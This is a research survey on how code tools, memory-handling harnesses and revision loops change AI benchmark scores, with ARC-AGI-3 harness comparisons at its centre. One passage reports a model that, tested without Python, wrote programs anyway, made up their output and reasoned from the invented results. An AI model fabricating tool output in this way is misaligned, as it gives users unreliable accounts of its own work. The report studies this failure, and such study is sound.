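Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled the purpose of the code in each problem that TRICE-30B solved. TRICE-30B used code more often to explore, for example by working out small cases to guess a pattern or by listing every combination, than to carry out an exact calculation. Searching through thousands of cases in writing would take an enormous number of tokens.

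### Ordinary models with code against reasoning models

Code can also partly replace the long written reasoning that developers train models to produce. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) gave Python to four models that aren't trained to reason at length and compared each with a related reasoning model working in text. The eight tasks ranged from competition maths to correcting typos. The models were limited to ten steps and 16,000 tokens per problem.

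In one condition, a model received only the interpreter and instructions. In another, it also saw two worked examples it had produced itself. To get them, it attempted five practice problems several times each, and the software kept the solutions that best helped it solve the other practice problems.

| Ordinary model | No code | Code | Code and two examples | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
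| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 47.3 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 63.8 |

The fourth model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, rose from 29.4 to 35.9 with code, and it also overtook its reasoning counterpart once the examples were added. Code alone added about seven points for three of the models and nothing for Qwen 3. Most of the improvement came with the examples. Testing DeepSeek V3 with only the interpreter would have shown a gain of 8 points, compared with 28 when it was also given a few practice problems as examples.

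The averages hide large differences between tasks. DeepSeek V3 with code and examples scored 77.9 per cent on Collie, a test of writing text to exact specifications, against 41.0 for DeepSeek R1, its reasoning counterpart. It also did far better at fixing typos (80.4 against 48.4). But it scored only 40.0 on AIME problems, against R1's 70.6, and trailed R1 on logic puzzles and a number game called Countdown. Zhang and colleagues trace one Collie problem in which the model must write four sentences ending in specified words. It drafts a paragraph, runs a program to check the endings, finds an error and fixes it. A program can do this check perfectly, but on a hard maths problem the model must first work out what to compute.

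The overall averages weight every question equally, and more than half the questions come from the two instruction-following tests. Weighting the eight tasks equally instead reduces DeepSeek V3's lead over R1 from 12.5 points to 8.0. Code still comes out ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the mix of tasks.

### Losing points by having a tool

Some models do worse when a tester offers them a tool. Before any extra training, Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0 per cent on BeyondAIME without Python and 58.0 per cent with Python available. It made no Python calls, so the code can't have misled it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt offering the tool disrupted the model's reasoning. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost four points while making 7 calls per 100 attempts. With about 400 attempts in each condition, chance could easily explain a four-point loss but is less likely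 to explain an eight-point one. An ordinary version of the 30B model did use Python, at 1.4 calls per attempt, and lost almost twelve points.

Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger drop on Countdown, where Qwen 3 30B scored 94.7 per cent without an interpreter and 37.9 per cent with one. When it was also given two worked examples, it scored 87.4 per cent, still below its score without the interpreter.

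More tool calls do not guarantee better answers either. Early in training, TRICE-30B quickly copied the habit of calling Python, but its accuracy dropped as it repeated checks and got stuck in loops. Accuracy recovered only once the calls began to produce results the model could use.

A model also has to judge when it needs a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this for four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. They had each model try every problem ten times without tools. They counted a calculator as unnecessary for that model on that problem if it was right all ten times, and as necessary otherwise. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model called it.

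| Model | Problems where it needed the calculator | Share of those where it made no call | Share of other problems where it called anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 24 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 70 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 74 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 75 per cent | 31 per cent |

Overall, the models made the wrong choice on 27 to 54 per cent of the arithmetic problems. They did so on 31 to 42 per cent of the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA, for which they had a search tool. Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often but searched too seldom, so telling it to use all tools more, or less, would fix one habit and worsen the other.

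The models often had the information they needed to decide correctly whether to call a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and could often predict from them whether a problem was beyond the model. Most of the wrong choices arose when the models turned that signal into a decision.

These rates measure the models' choices about when to use the calculator, and a wrong choice doesn't always produce a wrong answer. A needless calculator call mainly wastes time, and a model counts as needing the calculator even if it is right nine times out of ten without it. Still, missed calls can leave a model's score with tools well below what it could achieve with them. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, failed to use the calculator on three-quarters of the problems where it was unreliable without it. The four models are much smaller than today's leading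 systems, which may choose better.

Models can also act as if they had tools that the tester hasn't provided. Some call a function that the harness doesn't offer, get an error and lose a step. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues found a more damaging case when they trained the 4B model only on solutions that used Python and then tested it without Python. The model wrote programs anyway, made up their output and reasoned from the invented results. It ran out of tokens on 44 per cent of its attempts at BeyondAIME, and its accuracy fell from 54.3 per cent to 34.1 per cent. Adding text-only solutions to the training data brought its accuracy back up to 49.0 per cent.

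The model trained only on Python solutions scored 53.5 per cent with Python, slightly below the original model's score without it. A tester who saw only the trained model's scores with and without Python would credit Python with the whole 19-point gap, although the training had created the gap by damaging the model's ability to work without tools.

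## How much is lost when an interactive test discards a model's notes?

A model's score on a task that takes hundreds of steps depends partly on what the harness saves between steps. The best-documented example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a harness that discarded its private reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent with one that kept it. The two harnesses also treat old moves differently, and an experiment on another model suggests that this difference may affect scores just as much.

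### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, in March 2026. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the grid changes only when the player acts. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying actions and observing the results. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so forgetting a rule makes them harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

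Players score higher the fewer moves they need. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation includes it only if at least two of them finish every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who finish it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number finish. If the baseline is h moves and the model takes a moves, the model scores (h/a)² for that level. A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent.

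| Moves by the model, with a baseline of 10 | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 per cent |
| 12 | 69 per cent |
| 20 | 25 per cent |
| 50 | 4 per cent |
| 100 | 1 per cent |

The last row can't occur in an official run, because ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human median number of moves. The model in the example would reach that limit at about 50 moves and score nothing.

A model that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus. The formula in the April 2026 paper caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a score of up to 132 per cent for a level, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. Either way, the bonus can only make up for wasted moves elsewhere in the same game.

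Later levels of a game count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 contributes 1/15 of the score and level 5 contributes 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent. A score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that the model finished 60 per cent of the games. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester, playing for the first time, scored 48 per cent on the public games.

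When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### ARC Prize's original rule against harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize ruled that official scores would come from models run without a harness, all with the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation wanted to measure how a model copes with a new problem, and a harness can contain its designers' solution to that problem. To show the risk, it released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

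It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested them on the whole public set. The scores were very uneven. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a harness and 97.1 per cent with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 with or without the harness.

ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do well on games their designers have seen but don't carry over to others. The two scores are weak evidence for that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the researchers started from. The scores show that the same harness can raise a model's score from zero to nearly full marks on one game and not help on another. They also show that the low launch scores weren't caused by the model being unable to read the grids, since it would then have failed TR87 with any harness.

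### What the model sees at each move

Software determines what the model sees at each move, even in a test without a harness in ARC Prize's sense. Suppose the model presses the left key and a red block moves right. It reasons privately that the red block mirrors the keys, then replies with its next action. Under what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, the next request contains the earlier grids, the model's earlier replies and the new grid, but none of its private reasoning. Unless its reply mentioned the mirroring, the model has to work out the rule again.

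The original prompt did little to encourage such notes. It told the model to reply with the exact action it chose, and mentioned that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, the foundation revised the prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to it differently from other models. The Standard harness now invites the model to include "any context you want to carry forward" in its reply.

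The Standard harness also drops the oldest moves, including their grids, when the text passes 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows at most about 42 grids, and one move can return several if the game plays an animation. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran a version with a somewhat higher limit and found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached it about every six steps. One late level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 moves, so a model can easily lose the start of a level before it reaches the end.

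The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the features that each company offers its own customers for managing long conversations.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Dropped after each move | Sent back with each new request |
| Moves, grids and visible replies | Kept as plain text until the limit | Kept in the company's own format until the limit |
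| Moves beyond the limit | Oldest ones dropped | Replaced with a summary |
| Invitation to take notes | Yes | No |

Both harnesses therefore give the model a scratchpad. With the Standard harness, the model has to select what to copy into its replies and keep copying it as older replies drop out of view.

### OpenAI's reply in July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 7.8 per cent on the official test. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had helped settle open problems in mathematics, so the company investigated the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on retained reasoning and compaction, which the company also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth. With these settings, Sol finished all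 six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past level 1.

The fall in output shows that Sol had been spending most of its tokens reinterpreting the game on every move. Once it could reread its earlier reasoning, it reasoned less before each action and followed a plan for longer.

Many reports compare Sol's 38.3 per cent with its official 7.8, but the 38.3 comes from the public set of games and the 7.8 from the semi-private set. The fair comparison is with Sol's 13.3 on the public set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, because it compares Sol's 38.3 with the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored on the official test. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion, it would have scored about 22 per cent. The same gain in logits would have raised its score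 to about 26. Both estimates are below Opus 5's score, but they assume that the settings help equally on both sets of games.

OpenAI argued that a benchmark measures the settings along with the model, and that testers should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize defended a uniform set-up as the way to compare companies fairly. Its co-founder François Chollet then said that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still off limits, but that general API settings available to every customer were acceptable. He admitted that using different settings for different companies might make scores less comparable, but considered this tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and costs.

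ARC Prize has since made this its policy. It labels Standard and Provider Adapter results and reports them separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". By default, it turns off code execution, and also web search because a search could leak semi-private games to the web. Anyone can submit a custom harness to the separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where ARC Prize doesn't normally verify the scores. One entry, OPINE-World, scored 78.4 per cent on the public games for $1,040 by having one agent play while another wrote and tested a program imitating the game.

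ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 a run, but its published runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $48,000. The policy also describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the April paper describes them as easier. Sol's scores fit the April paper, since it did better on the public games. It is safest not to substitute a score on one set for a score on the other.

### Astra's two scores

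When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it on both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
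| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |

The well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 come from the best run on each harness, and those runs used different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 36 to 60 points. It widens at lower effort because the Standard score drops while the adapter score stays near its maximum. Lower effort also cost more money because the model needed more moves and therefore more calls.

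Retained reasoning can't explain all of the adapter's advantage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard result. At that setting there should have been little or no private reasoning to save, so most of the advantage must have come from the other things the adapter does, such as replacing old moves with summaries, or from the way Astra uses its visible replies. TNW also reports that in the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort on both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times faster.

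OpenAI's launch material led with the adapter score, and some of its figures changed before publication. Fortune (2026) found 98.6 per cent in a draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists under embargo and 99.99 per cent in the published post. ARC Prize's own results include 98.6 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one run to the other. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company verifies its evaluations before publication and that such adjustments are normal. OpenAI also noted that ARC Prize had found 99.9 per cent in its independent assessment, a score that came from the adapter. ARC Prize's figures for the Standard score also differed, with Chollet giving 66 per cent in a post and the foundation's table listing 62.7 per cent.

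News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, and TNW acknowledges doing so. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable Astra score is 62.7. That is still an eightfold improvement in under two months, on a harness that discards the model's reasoning. Astra may have done better than Sol because of the notes it wrote. ARC Prize observed it turning the games into logical rules and inventing a compact shorthand to track the state of the board, the kind of note that can be preserved in a visible reply.

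TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives a similar pair of scores for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With reasoning retained and compaction | Points gained | Share of missing score recovered |
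|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3 | 38.3 | 25.0 | 29 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra, best runs | Semi-private | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 | over 99 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Official test | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 | 95 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Official test | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 | 100 per cent |

Even with better memory, Sol did worse than the average human tester. Better memory helped the three later models regain nearly all the performance they had lost under the Standard harness. Sol evidently had trouble with the games themselves, while the later models could win almost any game if they kept track of it.

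The choice of harness also affects comparisons between companies. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points on the Standard harness and by 2.5 on the adapters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on the Standard harness, with 81.2 per cent. Some of these differences may reflect how well each model writes notes for itself, a skill that matters much less once the harness saves the reasoning automatically. It is therefore unclear whether a higher score is due to the model or to the system around it.

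### When a lost fact can be looked up again

OpenAI turned on both settings at once and reported only their joint effect. Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, separated the parts in two experiments.

One study, by Lencevicius, used short artificial tasks in which the model learns a fact, does routine work for a while, and then has to choose the fact from ten options. In half the tasks, the model can look the fact up again by taking an extra step, and in the other half it can't. Lencevicius ran 200 versions of each kind with gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI reasoning model. One harness kept the whole history. The other kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, which no longer included the fact by the time the model needed it.

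| What the harness kept | Correct when the model could look the fact up | Correct when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Recent moves only | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

When the model could check again, it did so almost exactly once per task, and the only loss was the extra effort. Without that option it had to guess, and it got 15 of 200 tasks right, close to the 20 expected from guessing among ten options. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, got all 200 right when it could check again and none when it couldn't, but it declined to choose an option when it had lost the fact.

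The failure in the bottom right-hand cell was inevitable because the harness deleted the answer. The informative result is that the same deletion did no harm when the fact was still available somewhere. This helps explain why notes added so little for strong models in the box-search tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, where the software sent back the full record on every turn. It also explains why ARC-AGI-3 is so sensitive to the harness, because a player who has forgotten a rule cannot look it up and has to use scored moves to rediscover it.

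Less is lost in coding work, because the files remain available. Lencevicius cites a study of coding agents by Fan and colleagues in which making dropped text recoverable did not improve accuracy. But on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Mehta and Datta found that crudely dropping old text cut the success rate from 56.7 to 22.0 per cent.

Lencevicius also tested the sentence from ARC Prize's prompt that invites the model to take notes. The sentence raised success from 7.5 to 28.5 per cent when only recent moves were kept and the model had no way to look the fact up. The model wrote the fact in its notes in 21.5 per cent of the tasks and used it every time. The remaining successes are about as many as guessing would add.

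Summaries preserved some facts better than others. With summaries and notes together, the model succeeded on 92 per cent of tasks where it had worked out the fact from clues, but on only 43 per cent of those where the software had shown it the fact. Lencevicius treats this result as exploratory. If it holds more widely, compaction would suit games like ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to infer the important facts.

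The shorter history used 10 to 16 per cent fewer tokens than the full one but cost 2.9 to 4 times as much. Companies charge much less for text that a model has just processed, and dropping the oldest moves changes the beginning of every request, so less of the text qualifies for the discount. The same effect may have contributed to the high cost of Astra's Standard runs.

### Splitting the gap on four games

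In the other experiment, Lencevicius changed ARC Prize's harness one piece at a time. Gemini 3.8 Flash played four public games in each of four configurations. The table gives its scores.

| Configuration | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: old moves dropped, invitation to take notes | 18 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Summaries of old moves, invitation to take notes | 100 | 100 | 11 | 41 | 63 |
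| Summaries of old moves, no invitation | 18 | 100 | 14 | 13 | 36 |
| Provider Adapter: summaries, reasoning sent back, no invitation | 100 | 100 | 14 | 73 | 72 |

The gap between the Standard harness and the adapter is 62.6 points. Replacing dropped moves with summaries recovered 54 points, or 86 per cent of the gap. Removing the invitation to take notes lost 27 points (−43 per cent), and sending back the model's reasoning then gained 36 (57 per cent). Together, the three changes account for the whole gap.

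The shares also depend on the order of the changes. Sending back the reasoning gained 36 points for a model that had not been invited to take notes. A model that already had summaries and the invitation scored only 9 points below the adapter. Notes and saved reasoning seem to serve much the same purpose, so each looks valuable when the other is missing. Lencevicius didn't run a configuration with both, which would have tested this.

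The averages combine four games with quite different results. On SB26, summaries alone raised the model's score from 5 to 100. On R11L, nothing helped, and even the adapter scored only 14. Most of the uncertainty about notes and reasoning comes from FT09 and CD82.

A single run on FT09 also has a large effect on the result. Each figure in the table comes from one counted run. The model's first two attempts at FT09 with summaries and no invitation ended when it used up its allowance reasoning about the summary and returned an empty one. The second of these attempts had cleared five of six levels and scored 71. Lencevicius raised the allowance and ran the game again, and the model scored 18. Counting the 71 instead of the 18 would lower the share for saved reasoning from 57 to 35 per cent. Lencevicius had preregistered a prediction that the share would be at least half, which holds only with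 the replacement run.

Other weaknesses also limit the conclusions. Lencevicius chose games that were cheap to run and already had a large published gap, so the results provide little evidence about games where the adapter doesn't help. The configurations ran on different days, and the allowance for summaries changed partway through. The strongest finding is that summaries plus an invitation to take notes, without saved reasoning, matched the adapter's perfect scores on FT09 and SB26. On CD82 they recovered only about half of the gap between the Standard harness and the adapter. That result doesn't involve the disputed run.

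ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games suggest where in a game the Standard harness does its damage.

| Levels | Cleared with the Standard harness, out of those reached | Cleared with the Provider Adapter, out of those reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 39 of 47 (83 per cent) | 47 of 50 (94 per cent) |
| 4 and later | 15 of 26 (58 per cent) | 63 of 75 (84 per cent) |

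The advantage in percentage points is larger on late levels, as expected if the model loses more of what it has learned as the game goes on. But a run ends at the first level the model fails, so these figures mostly reflect how far each run got. On the logit scale, the difference in advantage between early and late levels could be due to chance.

Saved reasoning may also help the model follow the game's format. In the two configurations with summaries and no saved reasoning, the model returned 39 replies with no usable action, either empty or calling a tool that didn't exist. With the adapter, it returned no such replies in 737 steps. Lencevicius considers this a lead to follow up, because the counts are small.

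Variation between runs also matters for ARC Prize's scores, since the foundation runs each test only once. Lencevicius ran the Standard harness on FT09 twice, and the model scored 58 and 18, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points for that game. If all 55 semi-private games varied that much, their average score would have a standard error of about four points. Chance therefore can't explain Astra's 36-point gap at maximum effort, but it could explain the 3.4 points between its two best Standard scores.

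## How much do revising work and a better harness add?

Revising helps a model most when it gets reliable feedback on its errors. On a set of command-line tasks, three models that could see test results solved about 5 percentage points more of the tasks by revising than by making the same number of fresh attempts. Without test results, they solved about 3 points fewer by revising. The gain from a better harness varies far more, from nothing to tens of points, depending on the model, the task and the harness it replaces.

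### Draft, run, read the error, edit

A model that revises its work writes a draft, runs or checks it, reads the result, edits the draft, and repeats until the check passes or the budget runs out. Suppose it has to repair a website that gives the wrong age for people born on 29 February. It changes the date function and runs the site's tests. One fails, with a message that the function returned 18 instead of 17. A static benchmark would have scored this first draft, but here the model corrects the comparison and reruns the tests, and they all pass.

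The harness affects how well this loop works. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness they built that checks every Python file the model edits and includes any syntax errors or undefined names in its reply to the model. If the model makes the same call five times in a row, the harness reminds it to change its approach, and after eight identical failures the harness ends the run. Triframe, a harness described in METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), is designed to prevent errors instead. Before every action, several copies of the model propose what to do, and other copies compare the proposals.

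Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, studied Terminus-2, a harness without a built-in loop. It takes the model straight from planning to execution to completion, whereas Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, let the model keep checking and correcting its work. After reading transcripts, Shi and colleagues judged that Terminus-2 was more likely to fail on tasks that need repeated correction.

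### Five drafts or five fresh attempts

A model that revises its draft four times has had five attempts, and extra attempts raise scores even without revision. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.4, five attempts give it a 92 per cent chance. *AI Agents That Matter* reports that simple agents, such as those that just call a model several times, beat many complex designs on HumanEval at much lower cost. A fair test of revision therefore compares it with fresh attempts on the same budget.

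Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five rounds. In one condition, the models never saw test results. When they made fresh attempts, they chose the best one themselves, and with the other methods their last attempt counted. In the other condition, they saw whether each attempt had passed, and any pass counted. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

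| Method | What changes between rounds | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Fresh attempts | Nothing | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revision | The model reads a summary of its previous attempt | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | The model edits the harness and starts the task again | 71.8 | 85.6 |
| One harness rewritten for all tasks | The model edits a shared harness | 67.4 | 79.0 |

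When models could see test results, five rounds of revision solved 19.5 percentage points more tasks than a single attempt. Five fresh attempts would have gained 14.4 points, so revision itself added 5.1. That advantage is only four or five tasks, but it appeared in all three models. Without test results, GPT-5.4 scored 73.0 per cent after revising, compared with 75.3 with a single attempt and 79.2 when it chose among fresh attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own work can compound an early mistake.

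Fresh attempts also stop helping after a while. If every task had the same 67.6 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts would solve 99.6 per cent of them. The models solved 82.0 per cent, so they must fail some tasks nearly every time. They solved a few of these by revising their work with feedback.

The feedback in this experiment came from the same tests the benchmark uses for marking. A programmer whose project has thorough tests can give a model similar feedback, but someone who wants a legal memo or a holiday plan can't. The 87.1 per cent is therefore close to the most that revision could achieve on these tasks in five rounds, and the 69.3 per cent may be a better guide to work that nobody can check automatically.

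### Compute-equivalent gain

An earlier attempt to measure such gains put them on the scale of training computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the tool, prompt or harness. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

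CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train a model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model of the same family that matches the first model's improved score without help. Suppose a model trained with 10 units of computation scores 40 per cent on a test, or 55 per cent with a search tool. If a model without the tool needs 50 units to score 55 per cent, the compute-equivalent gain is 50/10, or 5.

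Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained further to use five tools, including a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5.

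The measure leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. The agent harness LATS had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, but it used about 80 times as much computation per question as the model it was compared with. Some of that gain may have come from extra attempts. Davidson and colleagues reported this computation separately and warned that their individual estimates were uncertain. They also noted that a fivefold gain on one test is less valuable than five times as much training, because more training tends to improve a model at everything.

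The calculation is probably harder today, because it needs larger models that have never learned to use the tool, and developers now train most leading models to use tools. Later studies have mostly measured what harnesses add in percentage points and in money.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes the accuracy and cost of AI agents, often for the same model in more than one harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* The benchmarks cover software engineering, web browsing, search and scientific reasoning. Most have results from both a specialist harness designed for that benchmark and HAL's generalist harness, in which the model does everything by writing Python.

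Most of the specialist harnesses raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. In the strongest cases, a model in a specialist harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress.

The effect of a harness also depended on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning, switching from the generalist harness to a specialist one helped some models and hurt others, and changed their ranking. On ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, the Self-Debug harness consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run.

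To compare the importance of models and harnesses, the researchers started with a regression that used neither:

ln(a / (1 − a)) = α + β · ln(cost) + benchmark effect + error

The left-hand side is the logit of accuracy, a. The benchmark effect accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so cost and benchmark accounted for about 52 per cent of the variation in scores, after a penalty for the number of variables. The researchers then added a separate term for each model in one version and for each harness in another. The harness terms improved the fit more. They built the regression in stages because most harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so a simpler analysis could have attributed the effect of an easy benchmark to the harness.

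The regression measures accuracy at a given cost, which may explain part of the result. Stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for cost removes some of the difference between strong and weak models. The same analysis without the cost term might well put models first.

Gundlach and colleagues mention other limits. They compare every harness with HAL's generalist harness, and many would have looked far better against a harness without tools. Specialist harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The data don't show which parts of a harness made the difference. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis behind the charts under the researchers' guidance, and the researchers have published the code.

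### When the model matters more

Other studies find that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of harness. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in five widely used harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The models' average scores ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 per cent, while the harnesses' averages ranged from 42.9 to 45.2. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its own company's harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

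A harness's average score can hide large effects on individual models. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into the effects of the model and the harness, their interaction (whether a harness suits some models better than others) and differences between repeated runs. For the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses on ShellBench, this method attributes about 96 per cent of the variation to the model, 0.4 per cent to the harness and 4 per cent to the interaction, which here includes chance variation.

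The interaction between model and harness is a small share of the total, but it is large enough to matter to someone using one model. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4 per cent in Claude Code and between 62 and 65 in the other four harnesses, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 41.9 per cent in Claude Code and 36 or 37 in the others. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was about 8 points, and the largest was 18. *OfficePrism* (2026), which tested ten models in five harnesses on business tasks, found a median gap of 8.6 points and a maximum of 15.4.

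Studies that compare less similar harnesses find larger gaps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses and found gaps of up to 28 points within one model. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 23 benchmarks in nine agent frameworks, and its average score ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 depending on the framework. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) puts the largest single-model gap on HAL at nearly 48 points, on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark asks a model to fix 500 real software issues from GitHub.

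These studies and ShellBench disagree partly because they compared different things. ShellBench's harnesses are mature general-purpose products that give the model similar tools. Its models range from the strongest available to the small GPT-6 Luna, and a wider range of models makes the harness look less important. If a published score came from one good general-purpose harness and the user has another, a difference of about 8 points is a reasonable guess. The difference could be several times larger if either harness is poor or unsuited to the task.

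Some of these gaps are also due to chance. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that chance could explain all but the largest of its differences between harnesses. Gaps reported as maximums, such as the 28 and 48 points, are especially likely to be partly due to chance because researchers pick them out of many comparisons.

### Which parts of a harness help

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, measured the parts of a harness separately. They started with GPT-5.4 in a harness that had only a command line, and an AI agent rewrote the harness over ten rounds after studying the model's failures on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. They then added each part of the improved harness to the original one at a time, without the other parts.

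| Part added to the original harness | Tasks solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
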